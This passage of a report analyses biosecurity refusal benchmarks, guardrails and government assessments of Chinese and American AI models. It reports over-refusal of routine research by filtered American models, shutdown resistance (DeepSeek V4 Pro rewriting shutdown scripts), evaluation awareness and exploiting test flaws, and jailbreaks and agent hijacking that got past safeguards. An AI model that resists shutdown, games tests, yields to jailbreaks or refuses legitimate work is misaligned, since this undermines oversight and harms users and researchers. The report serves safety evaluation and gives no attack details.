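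BioTIER's harmless prompts may also make over-refusal look rarer than it is. Beam answered 97.2% of them, but only 81.5% of the harmless requests on Reflection's own safety test, which covers many kinds of harm. Reflection reports that when it enlarged the safety-trained copy from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the training the same, over-refusal fell by nearly half and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by about 3%. The largest Chinese models are bigger than Beam, so they should also be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

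Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that ranking models by refusal rate alone puts them in the wrong order. Their company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, works on models that run research software, where one refusal can halt a whole chain of work. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a risky organism, or one from a tightly regulated organism or toxin. They scored each model by the share of tightly regulated versions it refused minus the share of ordinary versions it refused. This score, called Youden's J, is 1 for a model that refuses every tightly regulated version and no ordinary ones, and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing.

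Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 19 models, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions because it refused more ordinary tasks without catching more of the risky ones. The same subtraction on BioTIER's figures gives about 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.62 for Beam (with Reflection's scores) and 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused dangerous and harmless prompts at almost the same rate.

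Any measure of refusal depends on someone deciding which requests should be refused. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test that mixes 61 routine research tasks with 46 that conceal a hazard, notes that a test of refusal in biosecurity has no single correct answer, unlike a test of skill. SecureBio's reviewers had to agree on every prompt, but a developer who thinks virologists should not need to prove who they are could reasonably disagree about which ones to refuse. This disagreement affects the 149 dual-use prompts much more than the 249 catastrophic ones.

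### Where other tests agree and disagree

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly request harmful results with no medical or defensive purpose. They think any well-trained model should refuse at least 95% of them. They gave each prompt to every model five times.

| Model | Country | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 | US | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 100% |
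| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 96% |
| GLM-5 | China | 73.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 72% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | China | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | US | 10.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | US | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 1.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 1.3% |

Refusal rates range from 1.3% to 100% among both the American and the Chinese models, so a model's country is of little use in predicting how it will respond to such prompts. Weidener and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their main test, which found no significant difference between American and Asian providers. But that test is weak evidence because it compared only ten American models with six Asian ones, too few to detect a moderate difference, and it measured refusals of ordinary tasks, which indicate over-refusal rather than how models handle dangerous requests.

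Kimi K2.6 is the outlier. On RefusalBench it refused all 15 harmful prompts and about 95% of the main set, most of which is legitimate research, but on BioTIER it refused under 30% of the dangerous prompts and answered nearly all of the harmless ones. RefusalBench covers only protein design, which may explain some of the difference, but technical faults may explain more. Weidener and colleagues reached the Chinese models through outside hosts and recorded a host's block as the model's refusal. On the 15 harmful prompts, their scoring program also counted an empty reply as a refusal, whereas SecureBio checked the model's written reasoning when the final answer was blank. Until someone repeats the test on a self-hosted copy, the 100% refusal rate is poor evidence that Moonshot's model is cautious.

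Chinese researchers have also tested refusals, and some of their results are less favorable to the models than the American ones. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), Quan, Hao and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, built SPIKE-Bench, a set of 631 requests to design proteins like those in natural toxins, and sent it to 32 models. Twenty refused fewer than 5% of the requests, and only five refused more than 90%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 refused none, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.3%, Kimi K2 0.2% and GLM-4.6 13.3%. Two versions of Claude Opus refused every request.

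Quan and colleagues then tested whether the answers would be useful to an attacker. Software checked whether each response contained a sequence that resembles a real protein, and a classifier predicted whether that protein would be toxic. A model's risk score is the share of all requests that passed every stage. Across the 32 models, there was almost no correlation between refusal rate and risk score (−0.05). GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but their risk scores were 24.1% and 24.4%, because GPT-5.2 wrote plausible sequences often enough to offset its refusals.

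Refusals can still be useful despite the missing correlation. All five models that refused more than 90% had risk scores of 1.1% or less. Among the other 27, the score depended mainly on how well a model could write a plausible protein, and the more capable models also refused somewhat more often. The weaker Qwen models refused almost nothing and still scored low because they rarely produced a usable sequence. Refusal is therefore dependable protection only when it is close to complete, and a partial refusal rate is a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows what the model can do.

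Two American models had the highest risk scores in the test, Gemini 3 Flash at 50.7% and gpt-oss-120B at 43.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused only 2.7% of these requests, although it led the open-weight models in SecureBio's test. Quan and colleagues attribute such lapses to safety training that relies on wording, which works badly when the dangerous part of an answer is a string of letters representing a protein. The risk scores come from software predictions, and the toxicity classifier uses only a protein's composition. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would fold, function or harm anyone.

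DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. It refused most of one of Shanghai AI Lab's two sets of harmful requests and only about half of the other. Weidener and colleagues recorded 14.7% on their openly harmful prompts, and Quan and colleagues recorded zero. Percentages from different tests therefore can't sensibly be compared, though comparisons within a test are safer. In BioTIER, RefusalBench and SPIKE-Bench, a DeepSeek model had the lowest refusal rate or tied for it.

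### What a refusal rate leaves out

SecureBio's jury checks whether a response contains what the user asked for, not whether it is correct, so a confident wrong answer or a partly complete one counts the same as a complete, accurate one. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat their score as an upper limit on the dangerous information a person can get from a model. The score does not measure uplift. It is most worrying in models that also do well on tests of skill, such as GLM-5.2, which scored highest on Reflection's virology questions.

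A simple count of refusals also misses partial refusals. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of the 18 leading models they compared often gave real help with the study's riskiest tasks, though with caveats and omissions. How careful a model looks can therefore depend on whether the scoring rule counts these responses as refusals.

Refusal rates also change over time. On 2 July 2026 Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models they had first tested in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 points, GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12, and Claude Opus 4.8's had not changed. In May none of Gemini's refusals came from a block in Google's service, but by July almost all of them did, which suggests that Google had added a filter around the model. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Between early October and early November Grok 4.7's rate fell from 88.5%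 to about 80%, again because of changes in blocks around the model, while the rates of most other models stayed about the same.

Downloaded copies run without such blocks, so if a host's filter raised a Chinese model's refusal rate in any of these tests, a self-hosted copy would refuse less often than the published figure.

BioTIER also uses one plain message at a time. Marshall and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or long conversations in which a user approaches a subject gradually, and either could lower a model's refusal rate. Developers can request the prompts, so a company could train its model to pass the test, and SecureBio keeps a hidden set of prompts to detect that. All the prompts are in English, so the scores do not measure how DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models respond to the same questions in Chinese, which most of their users probably write in.

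## What protection outside the model adds

When SecureBio retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, nearly all of its refusals came from a block in Google's service, and the model itself may not have changed. Such blocks usually come from classifiers, which developers train on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. Developers can change a classifier's blocking threshold without retraining the main model, so these blocks are much quicker to adjust than trained refusals.

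Guardrails matter most against people trying to get round the rules. A classifier that reads the model's answers is trained separately for a narrower job, so a prompt that gets past the model will not necessarily get past the classifier. Attackers have to get past both, and skilled ones sometimes do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the American research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on many different forbidden requests, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

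The internet security specialist Rescorla (2026) argues that no one can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users. His argument covers every kind of AI misuse, but people who try to misuse a model for biology may not be sophisticated in the sense he means. Someone with a microbiology degree may know nothing about attacking a language model, and a filter that an expert in such attacks could defeat might still stop that person.

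### The same weights on different servers

Several hosts offer DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* states that NVIDIA provides the model as a trial service under its own terms and neither owns nor developed it. Since DeepSeek's own service switched to a newer model in September, people who want V4 Pro have had to use another host or run a copy.

Every host's copy of V4 Pro has the same trained refusals, but each host chooses its own filters. Two laboratories that test the model through different hosts could therefore get very different refusal rates, both accurate.

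An organisation that runs a model itself takes on the safeguarding work that a host would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and rule enforcement among the tasks a company running GLM-5.2 must handle. Some tools for this work are free. According to The Next Web, Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size.

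### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, is the most direct measurement of what guardrails add to a Chinese model. DeepSeek commissioned the report and paid a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the findings, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto them. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, notes that DeepSeek did not answer a newspaper's request for comment on the report.

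These terms remove the obvious ways for a client to shape a report. A consultancy that hopes for more commissions still has some reason to go easy on a client, but Concordia published several results unfavorable to DeepSeek.

Concordia's assessment covers risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports 36 evaluations, of which 16 measured what the model can do, 13 how readily it behaves dangerously and seven how well it withstands attack. Concordia compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April one and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails. The testers only sent requests and read the answers, without examining or altering the weights, so the results do not cover copies that users have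 modified.

V4 Pro beat the human reference scores on some biology tests. Concordia concluded that the model may lower the knowledge barrier for certain dual-use tasks, including troubleshooting laboratory work and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. This agrees with Reflection AI's virology results. According to Le Monde Informatique, the results do not show that the model could help with every stage of developing a weapon. V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas, although Concordia worried most about misuse in biology and cyberattacks.

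When not under attack, the August version was also much safer than the April one. Deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If both sets of figures use the unguarded model as the baseline, the guardrails recovered at least 70% of the loss in biology and less than half in the area where they helped least.

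Concordia's main findings do not explain why biology gained the most. Requests about dangerous pathogens may be easier for a classifier to detect because they usually contain words that rarely appear elsewhere, while requests for help with a cyberattack can look like ordinary programming. But virologists use the same words every day, so a filter that relies on them would hinder legitimate research.

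With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the assessment, though Concordia does not extend that finding to GPT-5.6 Sol. Without guardrails, V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often. Concordia therefore warns against assuming that a less capable model is less risky, because an unprotected copy of V4 Pro may be easier to misuse than a stronger model behind good filters.

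### Did the model know it was being tested?

A safety test is much less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Concordia checked its records for this and often found it in two well-known loss-of-control tests, one of which measures whether a model resists shutdown. V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia advises caution in interpreting these results.

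Other testers have also found that Chinese models can recognise safety tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, had tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios that threatened the models' goals or continued operation. Within a few months, the rate at which the Chinese models recognised the tests had risen from near zero to close to the American level. In a later assessment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that took no money from DeepSeek, cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise the evaluation (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026).

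None of these findings concerns biology. A short question about cell culture gives a model far fewer clues that the situation is invented than an elaborate story about a company planning to switch off its AI, so Concordia's biology results are probably less exposed to the problem than its shutdown results. If V4 Pro did recognise some of the biology tests as tests, it might have refused more often than it would in ordinary use.

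Concordia also noticed that the model sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which could inflate its ability scores. Concordia found few exact cases, so these shortcuts are unlikely to explain the model's lead over the human references.

### Openly harmful requests and ordinary-looking ones

In *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI study, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every openly harmful direct request, but almost none once the testers tried to get round its refusals. They used DeepSeek's own service, so the developer's hosting gave little protection at the time. Concordia tested the later August version and also found its safeguards weak under attack.

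V4 Pro refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER, even though nobody tried to bypass its safeguards. This is far below the perfect score on FAR.AI's direct requests because the prompts are worded differently. A model can learn to refuse an openly harmful request from its wording alone. Many BioTIER prompts read like a colleague's question about a stalled experiment, with no hint of bad intent, so a model has to understand the biology to see why the answer would be dangerous. Safety training that teaches a model to react to alarming language will produce a perfect score on the FAR.AI requests and a poor score on BioTIER.

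DeepSeek's safeguards therefore most reliably stop people who state a harmful purpose plainly and give up after a refusal. Someone who asks in ordinary scientific language may never be refused, even without a jailbreak.

Moonshot's models have a similar weakness. *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (Albanian Daily News, 2026), which carries a BBC story from September, reports that the security firm Mindgard bypassed the safety limits of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and obtained advice on biological weapons. According to the article, Moonshot began an internal review, welcomed outside testing and was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

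The safety non-profit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026 and, according to The Next Web, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology or offensive cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused the cybersecurity tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish that part of the evaluation.

SaferAI's zero is consistent with GLM-5.2's 33.4% on BioTIER, because SaferAI set dual-use tasks, while most of BioTIER's dangerous prompts are on catastrophic topics. GLM-5.2 may well refuse some of the most alarming questions and help with everything less alarming. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that a model's risk depends as much on its safeguards as on its abilities. By that standard, GLM-5.2 is a greater concern than a slightly stronger model that refuses.

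### What American classifiers cost researchers

In 2025 three leading AI developers put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Filters outside the model now produce many of the refusals on American services. *BioSecBench-Refusal* measured this by running models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as agents, in 16 combinations of model and harness, and recording whether each refusal came from the company's filter or from the model.

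The filter accounted for most of the refusals in most combinations. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine research tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. The share of routine tasks refused ranged from 7% to 74% across the 16 combinations, with Claude Opus models the strictest. The tasks came from published research. One was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms, but the word "toxin" could be enough to set off a filter.

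People who study serious infections are hindered more than people who study yeast, because the gap between refusals of routine tasks and refusals of tasks with a concealed hazard widened as the biosafety level rose from one to three. These levels set how strictly a laboratory must contain an organism.

The filters also often missed the dangerous work. Refusal rates on tasks with a concealed hazard ranged from 1% to 62%, so even the strictest combination let more than a third through. Combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the routine ones (correlation 0.91). The study attributes this pattern to surface wording, a weakness that would also explain DeepSeek's results.

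Those figures need careful interpretation. The routine tasks were not designed to be perfectly safe, and a cautious developer could defend refusing some of them. The hazardous tasks were fictional, and their writers avoided obvious warning words, which made the tasks harder to catch than most real requests would be.

Letting the model think about the biology before deciding might work better than screening for words. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they simply received the task. The gain is small, and it was measured on few cases because the filters had already blocked so many requests.

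BioTIER tested no Chinese models, so it can't show how much legitimate work a filter around DeepSeek or GLM would block. Concordia's main findings don't settle this either, because they report the 47.3-point gain in biology but not how many harmless questions were blocked. BioTIER's results for Gemini and Claude suggest that a host could add a moderate filter without blocking much legitimate work, but that a very strict one would drive researchers away.

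A host can refuse fewer legitimate questions by checking who its users are. BioSecBench-Refusal argues that an assistant open to the public and a platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard. Z.ai has already tried tiered access for hacking, offering it to selected security partners while it held back GLM-5.3's weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A similar arrangement for biology would let a virologist get answers to dual-use questions that the service refuses from other users.

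## What US government testing has found

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. NIST's newest notices use the name CAISSI.

President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first report, lists several related tasks. CAISI must compare the abilities of American and "adversary" systems, track the spread of foreign models and the state of international competition, and look for security flaws and foreign influence. The list does not include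 biological misuse. CAISI published six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, and only the one on GLM-5.2 is known to include a result on biological safeguards.

| Published | Model | Main subjects | Result on biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Ability, cost, security, censorship, adoption | None known |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability, censorship, adoption | None |
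| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability, cost | None |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Ability, security, safeguards | Yes |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK) | Cyberattack skills and safeguards | None |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattack skills | None known |

### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The most quoted result is that DeepSeek's most secure model in these tests, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, while the American reference models answered 8%.

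NIST's announcement does not identify the subjects of those requests, but other accounts give some idea. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy, describes requests for help with hacking and online scams, such as hijacking webcams and romance-investment frauds. One DeepSeek model complied with all of them. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* mentions phishing, malware and "other restricted uses". It gives compliance rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. These ranges may differ from NIST's headline figures because they cover more models. None of these accounts mentions biology, so the 94% figure is not evidence of how often DeepSeek answers questions about weapons that use pathogens.

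Like Cisco's score for R1 eight months earlier, the 94% comes from tests that used jailbreaks. Jailbreaks weaken a model's refusals in general, so they might well have worked for requests about pathogens too. Concordia AI's later tests of V4 Pro support that guess, since attacks lowered the model's safety scores in biology as well as in the other four areas.

Much of the rest of the report dealt with dangers to the user. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. These findings matter to a company choosing a model, but not to someone who runs DeepSeek in order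 to misuse it.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

In December 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models solved 40% of the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI also measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking echoed Chinese Communist Party positions and how many people had downloaded it. CAISI reported no tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, in biology or any other field.

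The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, was about ability and cost. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months, a figure that politicians and journalists often use as a general measure of Chinese AI. CAISI obtained it with a technique inspired by item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sit different exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

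σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of five subject areas equal weight.

On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. The American model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

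In DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro had matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it only about two months behind the frontier. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. It fixed its set before seeing any results and included two benchmarks whose questions are not public. V4 Pro did much worse on those two, which are a better check because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

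The overall lag is a poor guide to biology, however. In the GLM-5.2 report, the Chinese models are much closer to the American ones in science than in programming.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
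| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 32% | 48.4% | 70.5% |

The science scores have a standard error of two to three points, so GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are effectively tied on GPQA. The scores are close partly because the questions are easy for these models, and four models that all score above 90% can't differ by much. The two science tests also mix biology with physics and chemistry, and they don't test the ability to troubleshoot experiments. Still, the results don't suggest that a novice who chose a Chinese model would get biology answers that were eight months out of date.

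### GLM-5.2, July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the only one of the six with a known test of biological safeguards. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

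In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6) but much more often than the American ones (Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5). CAISI showed the biology results in charts and gave no percentages in its written findings. GLM-5.2 ranked in the same position on SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark.

CAISI scored each answer for compliance and detail. Other language models judged compliance, meaning whether the answer fully did what the question asked. For detail, CAISI listed relevant keywords for each question, and the score was the percentage of them that appeared in the answer. GLM-5.2's answers contained more of these keywords than the American models' answers did.

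Neither score measures accuracy, as CAISI notes. An answer can use every expected term and still give a wrong temperature or put two steps in the wrong order, and a novice would probably not notice. The results therefore show how willing GLM-5.2 is to answer at length, but not whether its answers are good. Reflection AI's virology results suggest that many of them are.

CAISI also tried publicly available jailbreaks on the biology questions. They often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, and CAISI called the model moderately robust to them. CAISI scored detail separately from compliance because a jailbreak can get a model to respond without producing a useful answer. This robustness offers limited protection, because a person who can get an answer by asking directly doesn't need a jailbreak. CAISI tested only prompts and cautioned that its results show the least a determined user could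 get, since anyone who downloads the model can also modify it.

The cybersecurity half of the assessment shows how much the wording of a request matters. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI wrote with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten long tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser without any stated malicious intent. V4 Pro had the same weakness in the tests by FAR.AI and SecureBio.

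CAISI described the cybersecurity questions in some detail, including their number and how it chose among 30 jailbreaks for each model. Its two-sentence description of the biology questions omits their number, their topics and what made a question "sensitive", which could mean anything from an alarming request to an ordinary virology question. There are good reasons not to publish such questions, but SecureBio, which also keeps its prompts off the open internet, still published how many there were of each kind and how often its three grading models agreed.

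The biology test also has no known set of harmless questions, so a model that refuses every virology question looks better than one that distinguishes dangerous requests from routine ones. Some of the American models' advantage in CAISI's charts must come from over-refusal, since Claude Opus 4.7 declined about a fifth of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but the charts can't show how much.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the turn to cybersecurity

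A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only cyberattack skills. In a simulated break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

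The testers ran only a selection of their usual cyber evaluations, citing the specifics of K3's hosting setup. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so the testers probably could not run the model on their own servers as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2. A biology test has been possible in principle since the weights came out on 27 July, but none has appeared. Reflection's run of BioTIER remains the best public evidence on K3's refusals in biology.

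CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). In the study's own tests, simulated attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, but never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic designed the test and sells a competing product, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution.

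Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model's hacking ability and published its results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that is fairly close to the governments' figures.

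Cybersecurity probably gets this attention because the evidence is easier to collect. A tester can watch a model break into a simulated network and count the steps it completes. An equivalent biology test would need a laboratory and weeks of work, and the details of a successful result would be dangerous to publish.

### The September advisory on copying

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They advised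 American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence about them and subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers.

The advisory is about intellectual property and competition, and the skills it lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot include legal work, writing, programming and mathematics, but not biology. It still matters for safeguards because, if the agencies are right, Chinese developers can cheaply reproduce much of an American model's ability without its classifiers, which stay on the American developer's servers. Some refusals might carry over in the copied answers, but a company that wants useful training data has good reason to leave them out.

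The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use. These slips do not refute the main charge, but they are a reason to want the underlying evidence.

### When the comparison with American models is fair

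In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models with the same filters that public users face, including any specialised classifiers their developers had set up. It downloaded the Chinese models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding guardrails, as a self-hosting user would. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. To check that the model was running correctly, CAISI reproduced two of the developer's published scores.

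This comparison is fair for assessing misuse risk. Someone seeking dangerous help can choose between an American service with safeguards and a copy of GLM-5.2 without them, and CAISI measured what each would provide. Adding a filter to GLM-5.2 would have made the test more lenient and less realistic, because such a user would leave the filter off.

Opus 4.8's low answer rate may be largely due to a classifier, which Z.ai cannot attach to a copy of GLM-5.2 running on someone else's computer, so comparing the two models is not a fair test of how well their developers trained them. A better comparison would be with an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. On BioTIER, GLM-5.2's refusal rate is 14 points below that of gpt-oss-120B and 63 points below that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. CAISI included gpt-oss in its 2025 report on DeepSeek but not in its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2.

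CAISI could also have measured the effects of training and filtering separately. Its capability tests used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview with the outer filters switched off and the trained refusals still in place. Asking those versions its biology questions too would have shown how much of the American lead would remain without the filters.

The comparison also does not cover hosted versions of the Chinese models, which most customers use. CAISI tested self-hosted copies, not Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, and warned that tests of those services could give different results, especially on safeguards. Concordia's results for V4 Pro suggest that the difference could be large.

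It makes sense for CAISI to switch off the American models' filters when it measures ability, because refusals would otherwise count as failures. But the resulting scores are for versions of the models that the public can't get. The public version of GPT-5.5 may be less useful to a person with dangerous questions than a Chinese model that is months behind it but willing to answer.

### Criticism of CAISI's method and motives

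Lutnick introduced the first report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. The Commerce Department employs the testers and also promotes American industry, so readers had reason to wonder whether the conclusion was decided before the testing.

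In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare, though he labels his conclusions about NIST's motives as opinion. He points out that NIST's report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. This matters to a business deciding whether to install the model, but it does not address misuse, because a model with no hidden code can still help someone who asks it for something dangerous.

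CAISI's later work suggests that it does not simply produce the results Commerce Secretary Lutnick wants. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test and that GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking better than other open-weight models. Its announcements for Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 include no statement like Lutnick's. In biology tests with different questions, SecureBio and Reflection ranked models in the same order as CAISI, though Reflection too has an American product to sell.

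The biology test falls short of CAISI's own standard. In a post about the science of measurement, CAISI complained that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. The biology test has this problem because CAISI did not specify how many questions it used or what they were, and language models graded the answers with no check on accuracy.

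Other critics want more testing. The former State Department official in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. The first report was published in September. By then, according to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000%. This is one person's recollection, and the official favours restricting Chinese models, but the September publication date is consistent with the account. The Kimi K3 report shows that a week is enough when leaders want results. The official estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular tests and calls CAISI underfunded even for its present duties.

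### What the public record still lacks on biology

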